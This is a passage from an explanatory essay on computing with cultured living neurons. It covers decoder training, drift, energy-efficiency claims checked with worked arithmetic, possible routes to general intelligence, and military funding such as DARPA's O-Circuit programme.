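P is a table that the program keeps updating to account for electrodes that tend to be active together. Each weight in the decoder gets its own correction, as in backpropagation. The output also returns to the culture as stimulation, according to fixed rules.

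*Online supervised learning of temporal patterns in biological neural networks*, the preprint of the Tohoku study, reports that this feedback turned irregular activity into a stable, structured pattern. The same system could learn waves with periods from 4 to 30 seconds. According to Tohoku University's announcement, it also produced square waves, triangular waves and a chaotic curve. The researchers had used tiny channels to guide the neurons into modules, because a culture whose neurons all fire at once is of little use for this.

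The signal sometimes continued after the training stopped, but the team still wants to make it more stable. (Yaron and colleagues describe earlier work in which Yada and colleagues used FORCE with living neurons to guide a robot through a maze, so the Tohoku study was not the first to combine them.)

### What can be copied

After FORCE learning, a researcher can save W like any other file. To save what the tissue itself had learned, an engineer would need to measure the strength of every synapse and the excitability of every cell. Electrode arrays detect spikes from outside the cells, but Wang and colleagues note that the arrays miss smaller voltage changes that do not lead to a spike. Even with a complete list of synapses, an engineer could not make a copy, because no tool can set millions of living synapses to chosen strengths. Freezing does not preserve what a network has learned either,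 because technicians freeze neurons before they have formed a network on a chip, and the cells make new connections after thawing.

This rules out several things that programmers do routinely. If training makes an artificial network worse, its owner can restore yesterday's version. A company can also train one network, copy it to a thousand machines, and fix a fault in all of them with a single update. It would have to train each of a thousand cultures separately, and they would not all behave the same way.

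"Knowledge transplant", the Illinois method for reusing a trained decoder on a new culture, copies only the decoder. With 128 electrodes and ten patterns, the decoder has about 1,280 weights, all stored in a computer from the start. If a culture had learned from feedback, as the DishBrain cultures appear to have done, the changes would be in its synapses, and a copied decoder would not include them. Kim and colleagues hope that knowledge can accumulate across generations of cultures. That is realistic for decoders, but they have not shown how to do it with anything stored in the tissue.

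### Drift and speed

A saved decoder can also stop working on the culture it came from. Patel and colleagues point out that synapses can change even in reservoir experiments, which don't try to train them. In Pisa, retraining the decoder daily was enough to keep accuracy up. Retraining lets a decoder adapt to responses that have shifted, but only if responses to different patterns remain distinct. In Kim and colleagues' cultures, these responses were still clearly separate two hours after training but had merged into overlapping groups by four hours. The cause is unclear, but Kim and colleagues suggest synaptic fatigue, plasticity, changes in the cells' ion channels and damage from too much activity.

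Cultures also spend much of their time resting. In the Illinois tests, three minutes of patterns alternated with twelve minutes of rest, which reduces the rate from 2 bits a second during the patterns to an average of 0.4. The Dresden culture rested for three hours after every three-hour session, so its average was about 0.03 bits a second.

These systems are slow because of the neurons, not the electronics. Barros and colleagues cite a system that responded to spikes with new stimulation in less than 10 milliseconds, and other equipment has responded in less than one millisecond. But a signal takes a few milliseconds to cross a synapse, and a culture's full response can last for seconds. According to eWeek's *Scientists Train Rat Neurons for Real-Time Computing*, the Tohoku system updated its output about three times a second.

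This speed is enough for many robots, since the physical world is slow too, but it severely limits calculations with many steps that depend on one another. At 5 milliseconds per synapse, a chain of a thousand steps takes five seconds, while an ordinary processor can do a thousand simple steps in about a millionth of a second. Brains compensate by doing an enormous amount in parallel. A culture also works in parallel, but so few bits get through the electrodes that the computer can use only a tiny part of that activity.

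## Do living neurons save energy?

Slow hardware can still be worth having if it uses very little electricity, and low energy use is one of the companies' main arguments for living neurons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. FinalSpark (2024) estimates that neurons can use over a million times less energy than digital processors. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that bioprocessors like its own "consume a million times less power than traditional digital processors". The quote applies the estimate for neurons to whole machines, which also need heaters, pumps and computers.

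### Where "a million times" comes from

The ratio comes from a table in which Smirnova and colleagues compared a human brain with Frontier, the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2022. Frontier reached 1.102 exaFLOPS, or about 1.1 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, on 21 megawatts. For the brain, the table gives 10 to 20 watts and an estimated speed of 1 exaFLOPS. If the two are about equally fast, the brain is roughly a million times more efficient:

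21,000,000 W / 20 W ≈ 1,000,000

The weak point is the brain's speed, which nobody has measured because synapses do not carry out countable arithmetic operations. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that giving nervous systems a speed in FLOPS may be "a mismeasurement". If the right figure were a thousandth of an exaFLOPS, the ratio would fall to a thousand. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), an overview preprint, puts the ratio between a thousand and a million.

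Smirnova and colleagues also estimate that a machine uses 10 billion times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. People can learn to tell "same" from "different" with about ten examples, while 10 million were not enough for a machine in 2018, and they multiply this difference by the difference in power. The calculation assumes that a machine spends as long on each example as a person does, but programs usually go through examples thousands of times faster.

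Their own example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, suggests a much smaller gap. They estimate that training it took 40 billion joules, about as much as an active adult's whole body uses in a decade. The brain alone uses about 6 billion joules in that time. If a top player needs ten years to become that good, training the program used only about six times as much energy as the player's brain.

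Fortune (2020) estimated that AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much power as the brain, which implies that the program drew a megawatt. Smirnova and colleagues' figures imply about 17 kilowatts over four weeks of training. The two estimates differ about sixtyfold, presumably because they cover different hardware or different stages of the program's work.

Smirnova and colleagues say that these comparisons only illustrate how efficient the human brain is, and that organoid computing would have very different power demands because cell culture takes energy. But Agarwal reports that, according to data from the Johns Hopkins research, biocomputing could cut AI's energy consumption by "1 million to 10 billion times".

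### From 47 microwatts to 22.7 watts

A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each one's share of the power is

20 W / 86 billion ≈ 0.233 nanowatts

A nanowatt is a billionth of a watt. At this rate, the 200,000 neurons that Cortical Labs' researchers put on a chip use

200,000 × 0.233 nanowatts ≈ 47 microwatts

(The calculations from here on are the author's own unless a source is named.) The true figure is probably lower, since young neurons use less oxygen than those in an adult brain.

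Zhou and colleagues took more than 96,000 power readings from 67 CL1 units over two days of typical use. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98% of readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5 watts. A unit therefore draws about half a million times as much power as the neurons inside it. If it held the advertised 800,000 neurons, the ratio would be about 120,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) uses the higher count, giving 16 million neurons for the 20-unit rack in Singapore.

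The millionfold advantage over Frontier shrinks to about a factor of two when the power used by the whole CL1 is counted. If 86 billion neurons are worth 1 exaFLOPS, then 200,000 neurons are worth 2.3 trillion operations a second. At 22.7 watts, that is about 100 billion operations a second per watt, compared with about 52 billion for Frontier. With 800,000 neurons, the advantage would be a factor of eight. However, Frontier's figure is for high-precision arithmetic. AI chips do more than twenty times as many low-precision operations per watt, which would put the CL1 behind with either number of neurons.

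Public statements about the CL1's power use are not all reliable. *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne*, the Business Times' version of the Bloomberg report, cites Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, as saying that each unit uses less power than a handheld calculator. A simple solar calculator needs well under a milliwatt, so this may be true of the cells, but the whole machine uses many thousands of times more. Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs launches first human brain cell data centre* compares 30 watts for a CL1 with "up to 6,000 watts" for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, but Zhou and colleagues give 579 to 641 watts for an entire GPU workstation.

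Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that the announcement of the Singapore rack contained no energy figures, although the company separately gave a figure of 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. High-density AI racks can draw more than 100 kilowatts. This difference would show an energy saving only if both racks did the same work, but a rack of CL1 units cannot run anything that people use an AI rack for.

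### The energy cost of one move

A low-power machine can use more energy than a high-power one if it takes much longer over the same job. In Zhou and colleagues' navigation study, a culture on the faster of the winning settings received its input for two seconds and feedback for another four. At the median power, each move used

22.7 W × 6 s ≈ 136 joules

The slower settings took twice as long and would have used twice as much energy. These energy figures are estimates from average power, since the researchers did not report the energy used per move.

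The culture's silicon opponent, a DQN, had eight hidden units. If it takes in one number and scores three actions, it needs 1 × 8 + 8 × 3 = 32 multiplications to choose a move, and somewhat more to learn from it. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives the power of a typical laptop processor as 150 watts. If such a processor spent 100 microseconds on each move, far longer than the arithmetic requires, it would use 0.015 joules, about 9,000 times less than the CL1. Efficient code might need only a microsecond, and the program would then use about 900,000 times less energy than the CL1, which is close to the advertised million-fold difference but favours the program instead of the neurons.

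Leaving the machine's energy use out of the calculation would not clearly reverse the result. In six seconds, 200,000 neurons use about 0.28 millijoules, while the laptop processor uses 0.15 millijoules in a microsecond.

This comparison assumes that the processor can switch off or do other work between moves. If it had to stay on at full power for six seconds, it would use 900 joules, more than the CL1. But no engineer would choose a laptop for this job, since a microcontroller drawing 50 milliwatts would use 0.3 joules in the same time. The CL1 also contains an ordinary computer, which could run the DQN by itself.

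Searching for good settings widens the gap in energy use between the cultures and the DQN. About 4,000 hours of interaction with the cultures at 22.7 watts comes to 91 kilowatt-hours. Trying 9,500 versions of the DQN for 150 moves each, at 100 microseconds a move, would take about 6 watt-hours, slightly more than the machine running one culture uses to make 150 moves.

Large language models use far more energy than a DQN, and Jordan and colleagues cite their consumption as a reason to work with living neurons. They estimate, based on an older model with 65 billion parameters, that generating 100 billion words a day takes 450 to 600 billion joules, or 4.5 to 6 joules a word. One move on a six-by-six grid therefore used as much energy as a language model uses to generate 23 to 30 words.

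Language models compare worst with living neurons on the energy used for training. Jordan and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at about 10 gigawatt-hours. But a company can train such a model once and copy it to any number of machines, whereas each culture needs its own training. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, reports that Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins thinks a biological system that learns might need several years of training. Three years on a CL1 would take about 600 kilowatt-hours, so training about 17,000 cultures would use as much energy as training GPT-3 did.

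### Food, growth and waste

*To brain or not to brain organoids* (Magliaro and Ahluwalia, 2023) uses figures for cultivated meat, which also needs incubators, nutrient liquid and pumps, to estimate the energy needed to grow tissue. Producing a kilogram of cultivated meat takes about 200 million joules and releases 13.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At that rate, an organoid weighing 0.4 milligrams would take 80 joules to grow. Spread over 30 days of computing, this comes to 30 microwatts, five times what the same mass of brain uses.

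On this estimate, growing the tissue takes almost no energy compared with running the machine. However, the meat figures are projections for commercial-scale production in 2030, and a laboratory that grows small batches by hand probably uses far more energy per gram. The culture also has to mature before use. Keeping it in a running CL1 for 60 days would take 33 kilowatt-hours, half as much as the following four months of use. A shared incubator would use less energy per culture.

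Warming the neurons' nutrient liquid takes more power than the neurons themselves use. On FinalSpark's platform, a pump replaces 2 millilitres of the liquid every day with fresh liquid from a refrigerator. Warming it from about 4 °C to 37 °C takes about 276 joules, or an average of 3.2 milliwatts over the day. Even if this daily exchange fed all sixteen organoids, the warming would use about 86 times as much power as their 160,000 neurons.

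A full account would also include the energy used for refrigeration, sterile air, disposable plastic and treating used liquid. FinalSpark describes its incubators and filtered-air hoods in its energy statement but gives no power figures for them.

### Chips that work like neurons

Neuromorphic chips, whose silicon circuits imitate neurons, are living neurons' most direct competitors for low-power work, and they need no food or sterile air. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* puts the power use of Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth in the milliwatt range. A chip that draws 100 milliwatts uses less than 0.5% of the power of a CL1.

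The brain's energy advantage appears when hardware is scaled up to its size. The Braille paper cites projections that neuromorphic systems as complex as the cortex would use kilowatts to megawatts. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* scaled up measurements from several kinds of hardware to a whole brain, assuming that each neuron has 2,000 connections and spikes four times a second. In this estimate, the brain was about 10,000 times more efficient than the best system, an analogue chip. A modern manufacturing process might make that chip 50 times more efficient, but the brain would still be about 200 times more efficient than the improved chip.

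Not every neuromorphic design saves energy. In the same benchmark, the digital system SpiNNaker did no better than ordinary processors and worse than a GPU.

### How many neurons would make it worthwhile?

Life support uses a largely fixed amount of power. A heater and a pump that serve 200,000 cells could probably serve several million with little more, so a larger culture would use less energy per neuron. The table shows how many neurons a single 22.7-watt machine would have to support to reach each of three levels of efficiency.

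| Target | Power per neuron | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| The analogue chip in the benchmark | 2.3 microwatts | 10 million |
| The same chip, 50 times more efficient | 47 nanowatts | 490 million |
| Half as efficient as a brain | 0.47 nanowatts | 49 billion |

A CL1 uses about 114 microwatts per neuron. It would need 10 million neurons to match the older chip's power use per neuron. That is 50 times as many as it holds now and equal to the Johns Hopkins group's target for a single organoid. To come within a factor of two of a brain's power use per neuron, it would need more than half as many neurons as a human brain has.

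Buying more CL1 units doesn't reduce the power each one uses, because each has its own life support. A rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, according to ChannelLife US, which is about 30 watts per unit and no less than a single machine uses. To save energy, a company would have to put many cultures in one shared incubator, or grow much larger tissue and find a way to supply it with oxygen.

More neurons also need more electrodes. Magliaro and Ahluwalia's figures imply that the electronics of a dense array use about 0.37 watts, which brings an organoid's total to roughly a megawatt per kilogram of tissue. If such an array records 1,024 channels at once, each channel uses about 0.36 milliwatts. With one channel for every 3,300 neurons, as on the CL1, the electronics for 10 million neurons would use only about a watt, but those for a brain-sized system would use more than 9 kilowatts, over 450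 times what the brain uses. Fischer and colleagues note that in some sensing systems, digitizing and processing signals already uses most of the energy.

Zhou and colleagues object to comparisons based on FLOPS because neurons do not perform that kind of arithmetic and nobody yet knows how to measure their capacity. They are right, but the objection also applies to the claim that neurons are a million times more efficient, which depends on a FLOPS estimate for the brain. Measuring energy per task avoids this problem, and by that measure the culture did badly on the navigation task.

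Defenders can also reply that a six-by-six grid is an unfair test, since brains do far more than that on very little power. Smirnova and colleagues give the example of a larval zebrafish, which hunts prey and avoids predators on 0.1 microwatts. By the estimate above, the cells in a CL1 use about 470 times as much power, yet they steer an agent only slightly better than chance. The fish has eyes, muscles and circuits that evolved for hunting. Adding neurons would reduce the energy needed for a task only if they also did more of the task, and that would probably require much better wiring than neurons form on a chip.

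## Would biological components change the path to general intelligence?

The human brain shows that enough neurons with the right wiring can do a great deal. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) describe brains as the only known platform to have produced general intelligence, which here means the ability to learn and do most things people can.

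Researchers could try to exploit this fact in four ways. They could grow living tissue until it is generally capable by itself, or put a small amount of it inside a conventional AI system. They could study neurons to find better algorithms and then run those on silicon. Or surgeons could join extra tissue to the brain of a person, who already has general intelligence. A result that helps one approach may not help the others.

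### Growing tissue until it is generally capable

In 2023, Smirnova and colleagues set out the most ambitious programme, writing that biological computing could be faster, more efficient and more powerful than silicon. They want to connect organoids to sensors and output devices, then to one another and to organoids of sense organs such as the retina, and train the whole system with feedback. They describe organoid intelligence as an effort to make a brain-cell culture more like a computer, the reverse of AI's aim of making computers more like brains.

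They say they use words such as "cognition" and "intelligence" only for the basic functions underlying those abilities. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further and call organoid intelligence a new paradigm for building "human-level cognitive models". That phrase could mean a model for studying human thought or a machine that thinks as well as a human, and only the second would be a step towards general intelligence.

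The best argument for using biological components is that brains need little experience to learn. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 games, and Smirnova and colleagues calculate that a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many. In a talk to the Foresight Institute, *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device*, Kagan (2023) asked "why would you model what you can harness?" He argued that blind people rely on guide dogs rather than robots because a dog can cope with a street it has never seen before.

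A guide dog is good evidence of what a dog's brain can do after millions of years of evolution and a couple of years in a dog's body, but much weaker evidence of what the same kind of cell can do in a dish. Some of the contrast with AI is also out of date. The 2023 programme gave driving as an example of a complex task in which energy use kept AI from matching people, but Waymo's driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities.

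Anthony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The New York Times (2025) that trying to match silicon AI with organoids is "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and cannot form an all-purpose computer. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because people learn chess and calculus, which nobody evolved to do. But they learn them with a cortex that genes and childhood have already organised, so the objection is much stronger for neurons that wired themselves up on a chip.

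Feng Guo of Indiana University, who built the organoid speech recogniser Brainoware, disagrees with Zador. He regards problems such as keeping the tissue alive as "typical engineering problems" and sees nothing especially difficult once the system is stable. His group has built phone-sized devices that each hold about six organoids linked by wires, and hopes to scale up to hundreds of clusters. Whether Guo is right depends partly on whether adding tissue makes the system more capable.

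### What 86 billion neurons would cost

A rough estimate shows which obstacles matter. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If every CL1 holds the advertised 800,000, matching that number takes

86,000,000,000 / 800,000 = 107,500 units

The machines would cost about $3.8 billion at the list price of $35,000 each. Geo News gives a lower figure of about 200,000 cells per unit, in line with what Cortical Labs' researchers put on their chips, which would quadruple the number of machines needed. The table also shows the cost at the discounted rack price that Jacobs reports, and the electricity use at 22.7 watts per unit.

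| Neurons per unit | Units | Cost at $35,000 each | Cost at $20,000 each | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 107,500 | $3.8 billion | $2.2 billion | 2.4 megawatts |
| 200,000 | 430,000 | $15.1 billion | $8.6 billion | 9.8 megawatts |

These are large sums, but a government or a big technology company could pay them. The supercomputer Frontier cost $600 million. Matching only the cortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, would cost less. Its 16 billion or so neurons would fill 20,000 units at the advertised density and cost $700 million. Maintaining the units might be harder than buying them. At five minutes of care per unit per day, 107,500 units would need almost 9,000 hours of labour daily, and the neurons would need replacing about every six months.

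The result would still be a warehouse of separate cultures. Smirnova and colleagues put the brain's wiring at 850,000 kilometres of nerve fibres, with 125 trillion synapses. Many neurons in the cortex have their own fibre running to another region. In the warehouse, all signals from a culture of 800,000 neurons to the others would have to leave through about 60 electrodes. The cost estimate therefore covers a brain's cells but not its connections, which nobody knows how to manufacture.

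Comparisons with small animals also suggest that neuron count alone does not determine ability, since machines built from living neurons are not yet doing what animals with similar neuron counts do. IO+ notes that, by the advertised figure, the 20-unit rack in Singapore has about as many neurons as a frog. A frog finds food, avoids predators and breeds, while the rack's builders had published no benchmark by August 2026. Kagan compared a single culture to a bumblebee in number of cells, then corrected himself to "a flat bumblebee" because the cells lie in one layer.

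Organoids may be a better route to large, connected tissue. Some in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard contain as many as two million cells, according to The New York Times, and one can have more neurons than a honeybee's brain. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the law professor Hank Greely suggests that 20 carefully chosen organoids joined together could be about the size of a mouse brain. This is plausible, since 20 organoids of two million cells would have 40 million cells in total, and a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. But Greely is comparing only size, and a mouse's abilities also depend on which brain regions connect to which.

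Arlotta's organoids suggest that neither a short life nor permanent immaturity is built into the cells, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compute with mature tissue. Her oldest organoids are seven years old, and the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a kindergarten-age child. The slow pace is discouraging, though, because the neurons took about as long to mature as a child's do. They also matured without any outside stimulation. Her group is now adding light-sensitive cells to find out whether sensory input makes organoids more complex.

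Someone who started growing such tissue today would therefore have neurons as mature as a kindergarten child's in the early 2030s, and would then have to train them. Two kinds of result would make this route more credible long before then. One is a scaling curve, in which larger pieces of tissue do steadily better on the same task with the same decoder and number of electrodes. HIVE does not show this, because most of its reported gains could come from combining the answers of separate cultures. The other is a single piece of tissue that learns several skills and keeps them all.

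Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln says it has something like the second result. *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports that the laboratory taught a CL1 system to play the racing game Mario Kart. In unpublished work, the system could still play after training on other tasks. Samitha Somathilaka, a member of the laboratory, says this points towards a general-purpose biological computer that switches easily between tasks.

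Whether the culture itself had several skills depends on where the memory was stored. The laboratory uses reservoir computing, which cut the training time from days to minutes. If the researchers saved one decoder for Mario Kart and another for each further task, the computer stored the skills, and the neurons only had to keep responding in roughly the same way. Such stability would be useful, since responses often drift, but the culture itself would not have several skills. The researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by testing all the tasks with one fixed decoder.

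### Tissue as a part of conventional AI

A living component would only need to do one thing that the rest of the system does badly; it would not need general intelligence itself. The obvious candidate is learning continuously from experience. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a preprint based on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note that a large language model learns during a long and expensive training period and that its weights then stay fixed while people use it. Attempts to make such models keep learning tend to damage what they learned before. Human brains update their memories every day, and sleep helps them do this with little harm to older memories.

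Barros and colleagues describe three ways to combine living tissue and AI. The two can compete, with the AI generating increasingly difficult patterns for the tissue to respond to. They can also divide the work. In a walking robot, for example, a culture might process rapid signals about touch and slipping while the AI keeps the map and plans the route. Or each can depend on the other. For example, an AI can choose drugs and doses for an organoid grown from a patient's cells, then use the organoid's responses to choose the next treatment.

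The last example is the most convincing because the question is how that patient's tissue reacts, so software cannot easily replace the organoid. This advantage has little to do with intelligence. In the robot, software could also process the touch signals, so the culture would have to do it better or more cheaply. Barros and colleagues say that whether the combination can do anything neither part can do alone "remains a hypothesis to be tested".

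According to Blaze Media's *Living human brain cells are training a chatbot to be 'more like us'* (2026), Cortical Labs posted a video in which neurons helped a language model choose its next token, the word or piece of a word that it adds to its answer. A company representative said this could help the model give better responses. When asked about holidays, the system recommended a cove in the Maldives that does not exist.

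The invented cove is the less important problem, since ordinary chatbots also make up places. A language model calculates a probability for every next token, and a program then normally uses a random number to pick a likely one. If neurons pick instead, the text will still read well, because the model has already excluded most of the bad choices. A fluent answer is therefore no evidence that the cells contributed anything. To show that they did, Cortical Labs would have to replace them with a random-number generator and have people compare the answers without knowing which was which.

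Speed is another difficulty. In the company's navigation study, a culture had at least two seconds to respond to each input. At two seconds per token, a 500-word answer of roughly 650 tokens would take more than 20 minutes. A chatbot that replies in real time has to read much shorter responses from the cells or use them less often.

### Software made from recordings of neurons

A developer could avoid the delay by recording a culture's responses to many inputs and training a small artificial neural network to imitate them. This network could then run inside an AI model as an adapter, an added module that adjusts the model's behaviour while leaving most of the model's weights unchanged. Unlike the culture, it would not need feeding and could be copied to any number of machines.

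An audience member at the Foresight Institute asked whether this kind of imitation could preserve what a culture had learned. Kagan replied that it was possible in theory but probably inefficient, because even one neuron takes a lot of computing power to model well. He added that if a task requires the same solution every time, "don't use biology". Kagan's reply is a little too pessimistic for the developer, who needs to imitate only the useful part of the culture's behaviour. That part may be quite small, as the two or three state variables in the lamprey's signals suggest.

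Some companies make much bolder claims about their products. Biological Black Box, a start-up in Baltimore, says it is building "a new computing life form", according to The New York Times. Sergiu Pașca, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that such publicity "has gone way ahead of what's been done" and called it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish.

The claim that recordings of neurons improve an AI model would be easy to check, much easier than a claim about living tissue, because the test needs no animal or incubator. A laboratory could train three adapters of the same size for the same model, one from the recordings, one from a simulated random network and one from the task data alone. If the first did clearly better on a public benchmark, and outsiders could download it and repeat the test, the recordings would have helped. A company with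 such a result could prove it within weeks.

### Algorithms learned from neurons

Studying neurons for ideas has the best record of the four routes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system of cats, published in 1962, inspired convolutional networks, which later drove major advances in computer vision. Reinforcement learning is partly based on research into how animals learn from reward. In both cases, engineers adopted a principle without reproducing the biology behind it.

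Smirnova and colleagues hope that organoids will likewise lead to new AI algorithms. Thomas Hartung, one of the leaders of that programme, told Spichak that biocomputing could help engineers develop neuromorphic hardware, though he expects long training times to limit its direct uses. Brown and Varghese instead see living tissue as the next frontier after neuromorphic chips. Hartung's proposal is less demanding, because engineers can learn from an organoid even if it computes too slowly to be useful itself.

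*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* outlines a possible experiment. Researchers would repeatedly send sequences of pulses to a culture of neurons until it learned that certain patterns predict certain feedback. Then they would leave out a pulse, reverse the order or deliver the wrong feedback, and record how the network's activity changed and recovered. If the culture adjusted quickly while keeping the rest of what it had learned, engineers could try to build the same kind of local correction into an AI system's memory.

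The small program based on free-energy theory that matched human neurons at Pong is already a modest example of an idea from biology working in ordinary software. However, the program did not come from observing a culture, and this is the main weakness in the case for using dishes. Hubel and Wiesel studied living cats, whose neurons had developed normally and received visual input. A culture has no eyes and no dopamine system, so it may lack the mechanisms that make animals such good learners. However, researchers can stimulate and record from the same small network for months under controlled conditions, which is much harder in an animal.

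Fellous and colleagues want AI to draw broadly on neuroscience, and most of their proposals do not involve living tissue. They suspect that a general intelligence needs a body, or at least a simulated one, because every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body. If they are right, the most useful lessons may come from studying whole animals acting in the world. They would still favour running the resulting AI on efficient silicon.

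This route would matter if a learning rule discovered in cultures worked better than existing methods at letting an AI model keep learning without forgetting. That could happen within a few years, since it would not require building larger tissue first. This route also best fits what many of the scientists say they want. David Haussler, a senior researcher on the cart-pole study, has said that his group does not aim to replace computers, and Smirnova's team uses its organoids mainly to understand and treat disease.

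### Adding tissue to a human brain

A person already has general intelligence, so extra brain tissue would only have to improve it. The human cortex is much larger than a chimpanzee's but consists of similar cells, which is some evidence that adding tissue could help. Surgeons might transplant the tissue into the skull, or engineers might keep it alive in a vat and connect it to the brain electronically.

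In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered biological paths to greater-than-human intelligence. He thought biological enhancement could probably produce people more capable than anyone alive, but machines had far more room to improve. The biological method he took most seriously was genetic selection of embryos. He was sceptical of brain implants, partly because surgery is risky and partly because the eyes already deliver nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain. A faster connection would not help a person understand more, because the brain still has to make sense of the data after it arrives.

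That objection does not quite apply to added tissue, which would supply more neurons to do the understanding rather than more data. But those neurons would have to work closely with the existing ones. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while Neuralink's first implant in a person had 1,024 electrodes. A vat of neurons connected through such an implant would have about 1/200,000 as many channels to the brain as the two halves have to each other, so it would be closer to a separate system that communicates slowly with the brain than to an extra piece of cortex.

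A transplant avoids this problem because nerve fibres make the connections. Stanford's transplants of human organoids into newborn rats are the strongest evidence for this route, since no electronic link between a brain and a culture has produced comparable results. But the rats had no working immune system, and the experiment did not show that the extra tissue made them smarter. An adult human brain would probably form new connections less readily than a newborn rat's, and the skull has very little spare room.

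For this route to matter, a graft would first have to make a healthy animal better at learning than its littermates, without causing seizures or tumours. Researchers would then have to show the same gain in people, probably testing patients with brain damage before healthy volunteers. Each graft might also need years to mature. All of this would probably take at least a few decades.

*biological superintelligence a solution to ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents biological superintelligence as an underrated alternative to research on making AI safe, provided that it arrives before artificial general intelligence. The post suggests using AI that is still less capable than people to speed up the biology. This is sensible, but the same AI could also speed up AI development, where experiments do not have to wait for cells to grow.

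### The pace of tissue and the pace of AI

The DishBrain paper appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2023, Kagan said that programs like ChatGPT worked only within a very narrow range of tasks. In January 2026, Fellous and colleagues, who are critical of language models in many ways, wrote that the models had reached human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks and could do some kinds of reasoning.

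Over the same period, living neurons went from playing Pong to playing Doom, though in Doom trained software handled both their input and their output. Thompson reports that in October 2026 Cortical Labs' HIVE beat a deep Q-network at guiding a character around a grid. DeepMind introduced deep Q-networks in 2013, and Pong was among the first games they played. The comparison is useful for studying learning from little data, but it is with a thirteen-year-old method. No living system has yet attempted the tasks companies now use to compare their AI models.

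Proponents disagree on how fast their field will move. Kagan said in 2023 that general intelligence was further away than uses in medicine, "if that's the goal we can reach". He thought progress might become exponential as more groups joined in, but could also slow once researchers had used up decades of earlier work. He expected drug testing and disease modelling to come first, then some very simple practical applications, and so far that looks about right. He also compared the field to the computer industry in the 1960s and 1970s, which would put its equivalent of the smartphone more than 30 years away. In May 2026 Geo News quoted him saying the CL1 was "not aimed to replace what AI is doing".

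Fred Jordan of FinalSpark told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers would be "way more useful than quantum computers today". Quantum computers have few practical uses so far, so this forecast could come true without biocomputers mattering much to AI. Jordan's history is also a reason for caution about such predictions. He and his co-founder first tried to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks. They turned to living cells partly because those networks, which later became the basis of large language models, were not improving as they had hoped.

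Smirnova is more cautious. In Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, she compares fully reproducing the brain in the laboratory to the Human Genome Project, and says the work is at a stage equivalent to knowing which nucleotides DNA contains. Chemists knew that many decades before anyone sequenced a human genome.

More users could speed up progress. Yeni Akit reports that, according to Cortical Labs, about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay for remote access and another 4,000 people are waiting. AI is starting to help too. FinalSpark has connected its platform to a language model that designs and runs experiments on the organoids, and Jordan told Spichak that the research was about as good as it would have been without the model. Software that can work around the clock could be valuable because researchers search for stimulation settings by trial and error. But each new CL1 culture would still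 take about two months to mature on its chip.

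## Would hybrid systems carry different risks from other AI?

Today's hybrid systems are not capable enough to pose the dangers people associate with advanced AI. The best cultures can tell a 0 from a 1, or steer an agent around a small grid somewhat better than chance. They cannot write software, plan an attack or deceive anyone, and anyone who wanted those abilities would use a language model. A CL1 has the hazards of a cell-culture laboratory and of whatever its owner connects to it.

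A hybrid might carry different risks if it were about as capable as the leading AI systems and relied on living tissue for an essential part of its work. Nobody has built such a system, and there appears to be little published analysis of whether it would be safer or more dangerous than other AI. *Intersection between the biological and digital*, a journal editorial, describes the field's main ethics review as dealing with consciousness, moral status and governance. *Biological Engineering* (2025) says that regulatory pathways for combinations of living and non-living parts have yet to be defined. The arguments below are therefore the author's own unless a source is named.

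### What armed forces are paying for

Military and intelligence agencies already fund this work. Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding* reports that an Australian national security programme granted almost A$600,000 to a project with Cortical Labs on brain cell cultures that keep learning. Taipei Times (2023) names the funders as the Department of Defence and the Office of National Intelligence. The sum is typical of a university research grant and far too small to pay for developing a weapon.

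DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a larger and more specific plan. Under *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), it offers $36 million over 32 months to about five to seven teams. According to the *O-Circuit* page, the reason is that AI needs a lot of electricity, which is hard to supply to troops in the field.

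Some teams will try to get neural tissue to play a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Random play scores about 310, and a person with two hours of practice scores about 16,000. The tissue has to score more than 2,200 in the first phase and more than 16,000 in the second, and retain the skill for 24 hours and later for 72. These goals are ambitious, since the organoids that balanced a pole in Santa Cruz had returned to their starting level after 45 minutes.

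Other teams will connect tissue to biological smell sensors and use it to guide a drone. The drone has to find the source of a chemical up to 50 metres away, within 15 minutes at first and later within five. The suggested chemicals include ingredients of explosives and harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons. Finding a bomb is a defensive use. A similar drone might also help to track a person or guide a weapon, although neither is a goal of the programme.

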